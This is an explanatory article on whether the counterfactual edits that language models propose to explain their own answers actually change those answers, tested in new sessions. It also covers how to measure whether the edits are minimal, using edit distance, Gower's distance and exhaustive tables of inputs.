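# Do the edits language models propose to change their own answers work, and are they minimal?

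## Counterfactual edits as explanations

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by describing how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change. People often give such explanations ("had you applied by Friday, you would have got the place"), and since 2017 researchers have used them to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems. Researchers can get one from a language model unusually directly, by asking the model for it.

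Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. A clinician gives a language model the details of a 60-year-old man whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 135 mmHg, and the model predicts a high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would need to be different for it to predict low risk. The model replies that it would have done so if his systolic blood pressure had been 110 mmHg.

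That reply contains a counterfactual edit, which is a changed version of an input, offered as one that would have produced a different answer. Here the edit changes only the man's blood pressure and leaves his age and sex the same. If the reply is correct, the clinician learns that the prediction depends on blood pressure and that a drop of 25 mmHg is enough to reverse it, which gives the patient a target. The clinician can also check the edit against medical knowledge, since an edit that changed only the man's surname would be a good reason to distrust the model.

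The reply is about the model, though, and only indirectly about the patient. It implies that the model would give a different label to a record identical to his except for a blood pressure of 110. It doesn't imply that lowering his blood pressure to that level would protect his heart. A model that is badly wrong about cardiology can still produce an accurate edit, so anyone who takes the edit as medical advice is also assuming that the model is right about medicine.

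### From possible worlds to loan decisions

Philosophers studied counterfactual conditionals long before computer scientists did. They found it unclear what could make such a sentence true, since it concerns something that did not happen. David Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) with "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". On his account, this is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds where they lack tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as the missing tails allow. A world where tailless kangaroos stay upright because there is hardly any gravity does not count against the sentence, since it differs from ours more than it needs to.

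Philosophers call these alternative states of affairs possible worlds. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), a conditional is true when its "then" part holds in all the most similar worlds where its "if" part holds. Robert Stalnaker published a closely related analysis in 1968.

Adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. Striking a dry match would light it, but striking it in a room without oxygen would not. The analysis explains this because the nearest world that meets both conditions may be more distant than the nearest one that meets only the first. Similarly, a low-risk answer for this man at 110 mmHg does not imply the same answer for an 80-year-old at 110. A counterfactual edit is a claim about one complete input, with the named values changed and everything else kept the same.

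The meaning of "similar" remained loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that New York and San Francisco are similar in their cost of living but not in their topography. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), Lewis himself admitted that this looseness was the weak spot of his theory. The same problem arises with computer models, where somebody has to choose a numerical measure of distance between inputs.

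Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought counterfactual explanations to machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. They wanted explanations to help the people affected understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before trying again. None of these aims requires seeing the system's internals. A large neural network computes its output from millions of numbers, and seeing them all would not help the applicant understand the decision. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on external facts, so the lender also doesn't have to disclose trade secrets.

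They define an explanation as a statement that a score came out because certain variables had certain values, and that a different score would have come out if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. They added that an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, adapting Lewis's idea of the closest possible world. For Lewis, closeness helps determine whether a conditional is true. With a computer model, anyone with access can check that by entering the changed values and reading off the answer, so closeness instead serves to select one worth reporting from a great many true conditionals. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes the correspondence explicit by treating data points as worlds and the original input as the actual world.

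Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactual explanations as something companies could offer voluntarily, because they read the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as containing no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union later ruled on such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". Giving her a complex formula would not satisfy that right, but telling her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result might, and such an explanation is very close to a counterfactual edit.

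### Validity and minimality

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "high risk" and "low risk". A language model acts as a classifier whenever a question allows only the answers on such a list. Here, f(x) denotes the model's answer to input x, and each possible input is a point in a space with one axis for each feature, such as blood pressure or age. The decision boundary separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other. This boundary is a by-product of training, and an outsider can trace it only by giving the model different inputs and observing its answers.

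An edit is valid if it produces the intended different answer when someone gives it to the model afresh; it has then crossed the decision boundary. The minimal counterfactual is the valid edit nearest to the original input under a stated distance. One formula holds both ideas:

x* = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, y′ the answer the user asked for, x′ any candidate edit, and d(x, x′) the distance between x and x′. "Arg min" means "the candidate that makes this quantity smallest". The chosen edit is therefore the candidate closest to x among those that get the answer y′.

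The condition varies slightly between papers. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, specify a target answer, as the formula above does, whereas Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, require only that the answer change. These conditions are equivalent when there are two possible answers, but with three, an edit meant to turn a film review from negative to positive might only make it neutral, which meets the second condition but not the first.

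As an invented example, suppose that for this 60-year-old man the model answers "high" at every whole-number reading of 128 or more and "low" at every reading below. Then 110 is a valid edit and 130 is an invalid one. If only blood pressure may change, the minimal counterfactual is 127. If age may change too, suppose the model would also answer "low" for a 54-year-old at 135. Whether six years is a smaller change than eight mmHg depends on the choice of d. One choice is Gower's distance, which puts all the features on a common scale. Excess distance builds on it to measure how far an edit overshoots.

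Several valid edits can tie for nearest. Stalnaker assumed that there is never more than one closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* joins tied edits with an "or" into a single explanation. There may also be no nearest edit. If blood pressure could take any decimal value, 127.99 would be nearer than 127.9, 127.999 would be nearer still, and so on without end. Lewis declined to rule out a similar endless series of ever-closer possible worlds. Whole-number readings avoid the problem because any range contains only finitely many of them.

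A reply lacks validity if the model proposes 130 but still answers "high" when the clinician enters a record with 130 in it. The explanation was then a false statement about the model. A clinician who doesn't run that check has no way to notice, because 130 is a medically sensible number and the sentence around it reads well. Kalyvas and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may have little to do with what drives a model's behaviour. The clinician will wrongly believe that the boundary lies between 130 and 135, and a patient who lowers his blood pressure to 130 will expect a new prediction and not get it.

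A valid edit can also be nearly useless. Suppose the model says it would have predicted low risk for a 25-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 95. This is very likely true, but the clinician could have guessed it without the model and can't tell which of the three changes changed the prediction. A valid edit shows only that the decision boundary lies somewhere between the original and the edited input. An edit to 127 places the boundary within a range of eight mmHg, while the edit to the young woman leaves most of the input space open. The textual equivalent is reversing the verdict on a hostile film review by replacing the whole review with a rave. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) makes a similar point about explanations that delete the important words. A model could black out the entire paragraph and pass the test, but the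 result would be of little use to a human reader.

A small edit can show more clearly than a large one what a decision depended on. Madsen and colleagues mention a hiring system that counted "chess club" on a résumé in the applicant's favour and "women's chess club" against them. Removing the word "women's" exposes the bias, which a rewritten career history would have hidden.

The smallest edit is not always the one a person needs, as Wachter and colleagues concede. It may change the patient's age, for example, which the patient cannot do. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, adds that an edit should leave fixed characteristics alone and change few features, since people find short explanations easier to follow. Changing few features can conflict with making the smallest edit, because slight changes to four features may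 add up to less than a large change to one. The smallest edit is especially unhelpful in image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to see can give a picture an entirely different label. Such an edit is valid and tiny, but it explains nothing to anyone looking at it. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues want the edited input to be realistic as well as close to the original.

They also caution that one counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. If the nearest edit changes an applicant's race, then under the distances they consider, the decision depended on race. Even if it doesn't change race, the decision may still have depended on it. So an edit to 127 mmHg would not show that the patient's sex had no effect. They suggest supplying several different edits.

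These objections concern how useful the nearest edit is to a patient or an applicant. They matter less for judging whether a model can explain its own answers. A model can produce a drastic edit without any information about where its boundary lies, by describing an obviously healthy patient. It would need that information, or a lot of luck, to land just across the boundary repeatedly.

### Edits from the model and edits from an algorithm

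Before language models, counterfactual edits came from outside the classifier. A search-based generator tries candidate edits on the model and keeps those that flip the answer. Given a film review, it might replace "terrible" with "great", run the classifier again, and try other words if the verdict has not changed. Wachter and colleagues used numerical optimisation for the same purpose. Other researchers trained a second model to write the edits, often from examples written by people. Madsen and colleagues are sceptical of that approach because the people who write the examples cannot see inside the classifier, so there is little reason to expect their edits to reflect how it behaves.

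A self-generated counterfactual is a counterfactual edit proposed by the same model whose answer it is meant to explain. It takes only one more question to the model, whereas other methods, as Dehghanighobadi and colleagues point out, require heavy computation. It also needs no access to the model's internals. More interestingly, the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine the model's outputs, produce both the answer and the edit. In principle, the model could therefore draw on whatever produced its answer when it writes the edit, which no outside author can do.

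A valid edit does not prove that the model used knowledge of itself to produce it. Madsen and colleagues observe that a model which imitates human judgement well enough, both when it classifies and when it edits, will produce edits that agree with its answers without any such knowledge. For example, a cardiologist who had never used the model might also have correctly proposed 110.

Finally, the two sources of edits differ in whether the edit has been tested. A search-based generator runs the model on the edited input before returning a result, so any edit it returns as a success is valid by construction. When a language model replies "110", it has not yet been given the record with 110 in it, so the edit is a prediction until someone runs the model on that record.

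## Testing whether an edit changes the answer

Anyone who can send a model questions can check whether an edit it proposed is valid. Madsen and colleagues introduced this check for language models in 2024. In their example, they gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the résumé of someone with a biology degree and asked whether the person was a good candidate for a senior software engineering job. Llama 2 answered no. They then asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes, and it changed "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". When they asked the original question about the edited résumé in a new session, the model answered yes, so the edit was valid.

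The general procedure has four steps. First, the tester records the model's answer to the original input. Second, the tester asks the model to edit the input so that it would get a different answer, usually a specified one. Third, in the fresh-context test, the tester gives the model the edited input in a new session that contains neither the first answer nor the request for an edit. The question's wording should stay the same, because a change in wording could explain a new answer. Fourth, the tester compares the new answer with the target. Repeating this for many inputs gives the validity, or flip rate, which is the share of proposed edits that produce the target answer.

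Madsen and colleagues compared only the model's written answers, because many language models are available only through services that return text. In similar checks on classifiers, earlier researchers had deleted the words that an explanation listed as important and measured how much the classifier's numerical scores changed. Comparing answers alone is cruder because an edit that almost changed the answer counts as a failure, just like an edit that had no effect.

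### Early results

Madsen and colleagues tested five models: Llama 2 (7 billion and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 billion and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). These models are now several generations old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, partly because OpenAI kept updating them, so nobody could have repeated the experiment on the same versions.

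The tests used four datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, which the models had to classify by sentiment. MCTest and bAbI-1 consist of short stories with multiple-choice questions, and the bAbI-1 stories are artificial and describe where people are. For RTE, the models had to decide whether one passage follows from another. The models could edit only the main text, not the question, the answer options or the passage to be inferred.

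Unlike in the résumé example, the experiments made each request for an edit in a separate session, so the model wrote the edit without seeing its first answer. An explicit request named the target, for example by asking for an edit that made the sentiment "positive". An implicit request asked for the opposite of the current sentiment. The type of request made little difference for film reviews but mattered more for the multiple-choice questions, where an implicit request allows several new answers and an explicit one allows only one.

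The researchers discarded every input that the model had classified wrongly. Without this step, a model that misclassified a favourable review as negative could pass without editing it. The explicit request would be for a negative version, since the review is really positive, and the model could return the review unchanged and classify it as negative again. But discarding these inputs also removes the wrong answers, which are often the ones a user most wants explained, and makes models harder to compare, because each model gets a different set of inputs right. A tester can avoid these problems by choosing a target that differs from the model's own first answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

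Llama 2 and Mistral consistently produced valid edits only for the film reviews, and Falcon did badly on all four datasets. Reviews are probably the easiest case because almost any enthusiastic text will count as positive. In RTE, by contrast, the model has to change the logical relation between two passages by editing only one of them.

Edits to one film review show how much a model can change and still pass the test. The original review called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and complained that it seemed to be set in America and that Kelly had an Irish accent. Llama 2 70B, asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, wrote a largely new one that recommended the film as a must-see. When the request was implicit, the model reversed nearly every statement, including some that had nothing to do with quality. It called Kelly's story "unimportant" to Australians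 and described the film as an American story that seemed to be set in Australia. Both edits passed, and a version that replaced only "awful" might have passed too.

Madsen and colleagues point out that a failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. It doesn't show that the model can't produce a valid edit, since a differently worded request might have worked, so they tried six wordings on Llama 2 70B. They still considered it a serious problem if even one wording led to invalid edits, because an ordinary user asks once and may well believe the reply.

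### Why the session has to be new

A chat model computes each reply from the whole conversation, so an earlier request to make the answer "yes" may lead it to say "yes" to the edited input, whatever the edit contains. Mayne and colleagues, too, insist on a new session, so that the original prediction doesn't influence the new one. A new session is also closer to real use, because a rejected applicant who corrects her details will submit a new application, and the system that assesses it usually won't have a transcript of her asking how to get accepted.

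Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by giving each edit to the model twice, once in a new session and once with the earlier turns still in the conversation. They tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and the DeepSeek-R1 series, on six datasets. The table gives the median validity across the seven models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

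| Dataset | Task | New session | Earlier turns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 94% (42–99) | 86% (32–100) |
| DiscrimEval | Yes-or-no decisions about people | 84% (33–90) | 67% (9–90) |
| Twitter Financial News | Sentiment of financial tweets | 82% (65–88) | 94% (35–100) |
| MGNLI | Whether one text follows from another | 72% (23–91) | 86% (29–98) |
| FolkTexts | Questions about people in census data | 53% (0–100) | 99% (0–100) |
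| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 4% (0–13) | 54% (17–86) |

The effect was largest in arithmetic, where keeping the earlier turns in the conversation raised validity for every model. Validity rose from 13% to 61% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small 24B.

In one of their examples, someone packs a care package. He fills a box until it weighs 2 pounds, adds enough brownies to triple the weight to 6 pounds, adds another 2 pounds of sweets to reach 8, and finally doubles the weight to 16. The model correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to edit the problem so that the answer would be 25. If the last step still doubles the weight, the box must weigh 12.5 pounds just before it, so no version with only whole pounds up to that point can reach 25. The model proposed an edited problem whose true answer is 22. When it received that problem in a new session, it answered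 26.

The edit is invalid because the model's answer to the edited problem was 26, not the target of 25. The correct answer, 22, doesn't matter, because the edit is a prediction of what the model will answer. The edit would still have failed if the model had correctly answered 22, and it would have passed if the model had made a different mistake and answered 25. A test that accepted any new answer would have counted this edit as valid, since 26 differs from the original answer of 16.

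When the conversation includes the earlier turns, it already contains the number 25, so a model can pass by repeating that number without solving anything. This is the most natural explanation of the jump from 0% to 86%, though the figures alone cannot prove it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues conclude that information that should be irrelevant affects how the models do mathematics.

Keeping the earlier turns can also lower validity. Llama 3.3 70B's validity fell from 90% to 77% on DiscrimEval, and the DeepSeek-R1 model's fell from 92% to 54% on film reviews. Perhaps a model sometimes sticks to the first answer it gave in the conversation, which would make a valid edit look invalid. Across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, keeping the earlier turns raised validity in 25, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 4. So no fixed correction can convert a result from a continuing conversation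 into a fresh-context result.

Even in new sessions, the median flip rate ranged from 94% for film reviews to 4% for arithmetic. Part of this gap comes from the form of the answers. Random guessing would hit the target half the time if there were only two labels, but almost never if the target were a number such as 25. A flip rate of 50% could therefore be poor on a two-label task but impressive on arithmetic.

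The form of the answers does not explain why models differ on the same task. On FolkTexts, Gemma 27B scored 100% and Llama 8B scored 6%. A good result on one task also does not guarantee a good result on another, since Gemma 27B scored only 23% on MGNLI. Model size and prompting for the reasons behind the answer first also affected validity, but not in a consistent direction.

These percentages count only the edits a model produced. Gemma 9B produced one for 16% of the DiscrimEval inputs and 0.2% of the FolkTexts inputs, so its validity of 0% on FolkTexts is based on almost no edits. A flip rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often the model failed to propose an edit.

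Dehghanighobadi and colleagues looked for a way to spot invalid edits without running the test, and found that valid and invalid edits often differ in length. On film reviews, the two average lengths differed by 61% of the longer one for Llama 3.3 70B, but by only 9% for Mistral Small 24B. Length is therefore a weak sign of validity at best, and testing an edit directly takes only one more run of the model on the edited input.

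### Passing without self-knowledge

A pass shows that the model gives the target answer to the edited input, but not quite that the edit caused the change. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model near its decision boundary may answer "high risk" once and "low risk" the next time without any edit. A tester can rule this out by also giving the model the original input several times in new sessions. Madsen and colleagues reduced the randomness by keeping the setting that controls it close to its minimum. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that raising this setting usually had little effect on validity, with some exceptions.

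Some users need only an edit that works. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl et al. (2025) have the model propose several edits and use the check to find a valid one. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the edit.

It does matter to anyone who takes a valid edit as evidence that the model understands its own decisions, because a model can pass the test just by imitating human judgement, as Madsen and colleagues warn. In the résumé example, most recruiters would guess that a computer science degree helps an applicant for a software job. A model that has learned this from human writing will tend to reject the biologist, suggest the computer science degree, and accept the edited résumé, because all three responses follow from the same common opinion.

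In one version of their requests, Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B to edit a film review so that "you" would classify it as positive, and in another so that "a human" would. They changed the classification question in the same way. If the model had useful information about how its own judgements differ from people's, the first version might have produced more valid edits, but the wording had little effect. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because a model and a person will agree about most film reviews, and the two requests then call for the same edit.

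A better control is to try one model's edits on another model. Suppose models A and B give the same first answers to a set of inputs, each writes an edit for every input, and the tester tries all the edits on both models. If A's edits flip A's answers 80% of the time and B's only 60% of the time, A may have self-knowledge, or it may only change its answers more readily. Testing B's edits helps distinguish these explanations. If they also flip A 80% of the time and B 60% of the time, neither model has an advantage in writing edits for itself. If they flip A only 65% of the time and B 75% of the time, each model writes better edits for itself than the other model writes for it, which would not be explained by opinions that both models learned from people.

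The control works only if the edits are small enough that the two models can answer the edited input differently. In the blood pressure example, suppose that A answers "low risk" below 128 mmHg and B only below 120. An edit to 125 changes only A's answer, while an edit to 95 changes both and so can't show whether either model can predict its own answers. If A regularly proposed values just under 128 for itself while B proposed values just under 120, it would be hard to explain this by general medical knowledge.

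Even a clear advantage would not prove that a model had worked out how it would respond to its edits. It might favour certain words of praise when it writes positive reviews and also give those words unusual weight when it classifies reviews. Its edits would then work better on itself than on other models for that reason alone.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this control, but they wanted edited texts for training data. That requires the text's correct label to change, not just one model's classification of it. Five models wrote the edits by first picking out important words and then changing the text around them. The same models and several others then classified the edited texts. The best classifier for checking training data was usually an unrelated model without special training on the dataset. A self-generated counterfactual, however,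 has to be tested on the model whose answer it is meant to explain.

Llama 3 70B wrote one set of film-review edits. When it also judged the edited reviews, its label differed from the original review's correct label in 85.6% of cases. The figure was 84.6% when the judge was Microsoft's Phi-4 and 73.6% when it was Mistral Large. Edits by the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.8% with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge and 86.2% with Phi-4. So the edits worked about as well on Phi-4 as on the models that wrote them, as one would expect if they relied on shared ideas about film reviews. The lower figure for Mistral Large might reflect some advantage for Llama 3 70B on its own edits, or it might mean that Mistral Large's labels are harder to change.

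These figures don't show which of the two explanations is correct. The edits were meant to change the correct label, not the models' own answers. The count also includes cases where the edit made no difference because the judge would have misclassified the original review.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to label a sample of 45 of the Llama 3 70B edits, and they gave only 42% a new label. Llama 3 70B and Phi-4 each classified most of the edited reviews as reversed. The samples differ in size, but the gap is wide, and it complicates the idea that models pass the test by imitating people. Models trained on similar text may share habits of judgement that people lack, and an edit that exploits those habits will change the label given by the model that wrote it and by many others.

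## Measuring whether an edit is minimal

The fresh-context test doesn't measure how much an edit changes, so Llama 2's wholesale rewrite of the Ned Kelly review could pass it. A tester needs a measure of distance to judge the size of an edit. The tester must also know how far the nearest valid edit is from the original to call an edit minimal, and that is much harder to find out.

### Closeness between texts

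The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Kalyvas and colleagues convert it into a closeness score:

closeness(x, x′) = 1 − edit distance(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|)

Here |x| and |x′| are the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

One of their sample inputs is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", which has 11 words and which the model classifies as negative. One sample edit, "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", substitutes four words and deletes three, so its closeness is 1 − 7/11, or 0.36. Another, "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", substitutes only three words, so its closeness is 0.73. The model classifies both edited versions as positive.

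Papers use different names for these measures, so comparing two papers requires comparing their formulas. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, divide the edit distance by the length of the original text and call the result "minimality", where lower values are better. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), "closeness" means how near an edit is to the training examples.

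Edit distance doesn't measure changes in meaning. Replacing "dull" with "boring" counts as much as replacing it with "gripping". Researchers therefore also compare sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

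This score is hard to interpret for counterfactual edits, because changing the answer often requires changing the meaning. When simply asked for an edit, the largest Llama model that Kalyvas and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.97 on film reviews but 0.74 on a task about whether one text follows from another. They explain that swapping a few words of praise or blame can reverse a review without changing the rest of its meaning, whereas edits for the inference task often have to change the people, objects or actions. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the model changed more than it needed to.

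In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) argue that a good measure of the distance between texts may have to combine wording and meaning. They used four scores. BLEU and ROUGE both count shared words and phrases, but BLEU divides by the length of the edited text and ROUGE by the length of the original. A third score also takes word order into account, and the fourth, BARTScore, uses embeddings to compare meanings.

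### Why a close edit may not be minimal

All these scores compare the edit only with the original text, so they don't depend on where the model's decision boundary lies. A model that returned the text unchanged would get a perfect closeness score and never flip an answer. Something similar happened in the film-review experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues. Llama 3.2 1B, asked to list the important words before editing them, produced edits with an average closeness of 0.83, but only 3.5% of them flipped its answer. Qwen 2.5 72B, given a plain request, had a lower average closeness of 0.78 but flipped its answer 94% of the time.

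Closeness is also hard to interpret for a valid edit, because the score doesn't depend on how many changes the model needed. The edit with three new words scored 0.73. It may be minimal if the model needs all three changes to answer "positive", but if a single substitution would have been enough, such as replacing "failed" with "managed", the edit changed three times as many words as necessary.

Finding out which is true would require an enormous number of tests. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 220,000 ways to replace one word of this sentence and about 22 billion ways to replace two. Most of the results would be nonsense, but the model would still classify them. Finding one valid edit among them would prove that the three-word edit was not minimal, but proving that it was minimal would require running the model on every smaller edit, including insertions and deletions,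 and seeing all of them fail. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, note that methods designed for tables work poorly on text because there are so many possible word changes.

Kalyvas and colleagues, who measure closeness, acknowledge this gap and don't claim to have found the smallest edits among all possible texts. They take high closeness as support for their edits being minimal, but only in the looser sense that an edit is more minimal if it preserves more of the original. Ross and colleagues' search algorithm stops once it finds a valid edit. For film reviews, the edit distance averaged 17% of the original length, and nobody knows whether 10% would have been enough.

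Allowing fewer kinds of edit can make an exhaustive search possible. If a tester could only delete words, there would be 2,047 ways to edit the 11-word sentence, and a computer could try them all. But the number roughly doubles with each additional word, and the result would be minimal only among deletions, because the search would miss replacements such as changing "failed" to "managed".

### Mapping the whole decision boundary

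Mayne and colleagues restricted the inputs instead. They built three small tables, loosely based on real datasets, in which each feature has a fixed list of possible values. Each table contains every combination of those values.

| Task | Question for the model | Features and allowed values | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more or less than $50,000 a year? | Age, 17 to 96; education, 24 levels from no schooling to a doctorate | 1,920 |
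| House prices | Is the price of this house above or below $1,500,000? | Area, 500 to 10,000 sq ft in steps of 500; bedrooms, 1 to 5; bathrooms, 1 to 4; floors, 1 to 4 | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, 30 to 80 in steps of 5; sex; systolic blood pressure, 110 to 180 mmHg in steps of 10; total cholesterol, 150 to 300 mg/dL in steps of 15 | 1,936 |

A template turns each row into a short English description, so the model receives ordinary language while the researchers measure distances in the table. They first asked each model about every row in the three tables, a total of 5,456 questions per model. The answers show which side of the model's decision boundary every possible input falls on.

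After each answer, the researchers then asked the model, in the same context, to revise the row so that it would have given the other answer. The request listed the allowed values and set a fixed reply format to keep the edited row within the table. The researchers checked whether an edit was valid by looking up the answer the model had already given for the edited row. The model had given that answer when asked about that row alone, without seeing any request for an edit, so the lookup serves as a fresh-context test. The minimal counterfactual can be found by calculating the distance from the original row to every row with the target answer and choosing the closest row.

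Looking up a model's earlier answer assumes that the model would give the same answer again. Mayne and colleagues set the temperature to zero for six of the seven models. OpenAI's o3 has a fixed, higher temperature, so it might have given the other answer if asked again about a row near its decision boundary.

The researchers never compared the model's answers with real prices, incomes or diagnoses, because the edits are meant to explain those answers whether or not they are correct.

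### Distance, excess distance and exact match

Square feet and bathrooms have no common unit. Gower's distance solves this by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and then averaging over the features:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) × Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

Here z is the original row, z′ is the edited row and p is the number of features. The sum runs over the features. The value of feature k is zₖ, and its largest and smallest values in the table are maxₖ and minₖ. For education, the calculation uses the rank of each level. A change of sex counts as a change across the full range. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows at opposite extremes on every feature.

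By this formula, the earlier change of eight mmHg in blood pressure is slightly smaller than the change of six years in age. Blood pressure has a range of 70 mmHg in the heart disease table and age has a range of 50 years, so the changes are 11.4% and 12% of their ranges. If the table had covered ages 30 to 95, the change in age would have been smaller.

Excess distance compares the proposed edit with the minimal counterfactual, z_M:

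excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z_M)

Mayne and colleagues report its average over all valid edits. They also report exact match:

exact match = (number of rows for which z′ is a minimal counterfactual) / (number of rows in the table)

If several valid edits tie for nearest, any of them counts as an exact match.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open reasoning model, answered that a house of 8,000 sq ft with 1 bedroom, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors was priced above $1,500,000. When asked for a version of the house that it would price below $1,500,000, the model proposed 2,000 sq ft, 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors.

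| Feature | Original | Edit | Range in the table | Change as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (sq ft) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.632 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Bathrooms | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |
| Floors | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.333 |

The distance is (0.632 + 0 + 0.667 + 0.333)/4 = 0.408. Suppose the nearest house with the answer "below" differs from the original only in area, at 6,000 sq ft. This boundary is invented for illustration. The distance to that house is (2,000/9,500)/4 = 0.053, so the excess distance is 0.408 − 0.053 = 0.355, which is more than a third of the largest distance possible in the table.

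Six tests are enough to check whether any valid edit is nearer than the house of 6,000 sq ft. Changing the number of bedrooms, bathrooms or floors by even one adds at least 0.063 to the distance, so any nearer house must differ from the original in area alone. The only such houses have 6,500, 7,000, 7,500, 8,500, 9,000 and 9,500 sq ft. If the model answered "above" for all six, then 6,000 sq ft is a minimal counterfactual. The same kind of proof for the 11-word film review would have required billions of tests.

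### Limits of the method

Mean excess distance leaves out invalid edits because an edit that falls short of the boundary can have a negative excess distance. In the house example, an edit to 7,500 sq ft would score 0.013 − 0.053 = −0.040. Including these values in the mean would let edits that were too small cancel out edits that were too large.

But leaving out invalid edits can make a poor method look perfect, so mean excess distance is informative only alongside validity. If a model always reduced the area by 500 sq ft when it had to lower the price, most of its edits would fail. The few valid ones would be for houses right next to the boundary, where 500 sq ft is the smallest change the table allows, so the mean excess distance would be exactly zero. Real models often behaved rather like this when Mayne and colleagues asked them for the smallest possible edit.

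Exact match avoids the problem because it counts every row, including those with invalid edits. However, it treats an edit that is 500 sq ft too large the same as one that changes every feature as much as possible. Neither measure shows how far invalid edits are from the boundary. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this and hope others will design measures that cover both valid and invalid edits. Their tables already contain enough information for such a measure, since anyone can calculate the distance from an invalid edit to the nearest row with the target answer.

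The results also depend on the distance measure. Gower's distance gives every feature equal weight, which has some odd consequences. In the heart disease table, changing a patient's sex counts as much as raising their blood pressure from 110 to 180 mmHg, so a minimal counterfactual will change sex only when moderate changes to the other features aren't enough. In the income table, one level of education counts as much as 3.4 years of age, and going from nursery school to kindergarten counts as much as going from a bachelor's degree to a master's.

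Other distances would rank edits differently. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* includes one measure that counts the changed features and another that adds up the sizes of the changes. Cutting the example house to 2,000 sq ft changes one feature and has a Gower's distance of 0.158. Cutting it to 7,000 sq ft and removing a bathroom changes two features but has a smaller Gower's distance, 0.110. Adding up the changes without dividing by the ranges would make one bathroom count as much as one square foot. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists Gower's distance among the notable options and warns that the choice of distance significantly affects the results.

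Mayne and colleagues tested this on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, by repeating the analysis with three other distance measures. Two of them add up the changes in the features, each scaled by the spread of its values, and the third uses sentence embeddings. For edits made without any instruction to keep them small, the mean excess distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.58 of the largest distance in the table and was highest with the embeddings. An excess distance therefore means little unless the measure is named. With all four measures, the edits were larger than necessary without the instruction and mostly invalid with it. The paper labels these results as house prices, but the figures for Gower's distance are identical to those it reports elsewhere for income, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

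Because the tables contain every combination of values, they include very unlikely cases, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The smallest valid edit may produce one of these cases. A model that proposed a slightly larger edit with a more plausible result would score worse, although many users would prefer its explanation.

Finally, most real inputs have far more features than the two to four in these tables. Twenty features with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to ask a model about. Mayne and colleagues expect models that fail on their small tables to struggle even more with larger inputs, where the nearest valid edit is harder to find. That is plausible, but their method can't test it because it needs the model's answer for every combination.

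## The trade-off between edits that work and edits that are small

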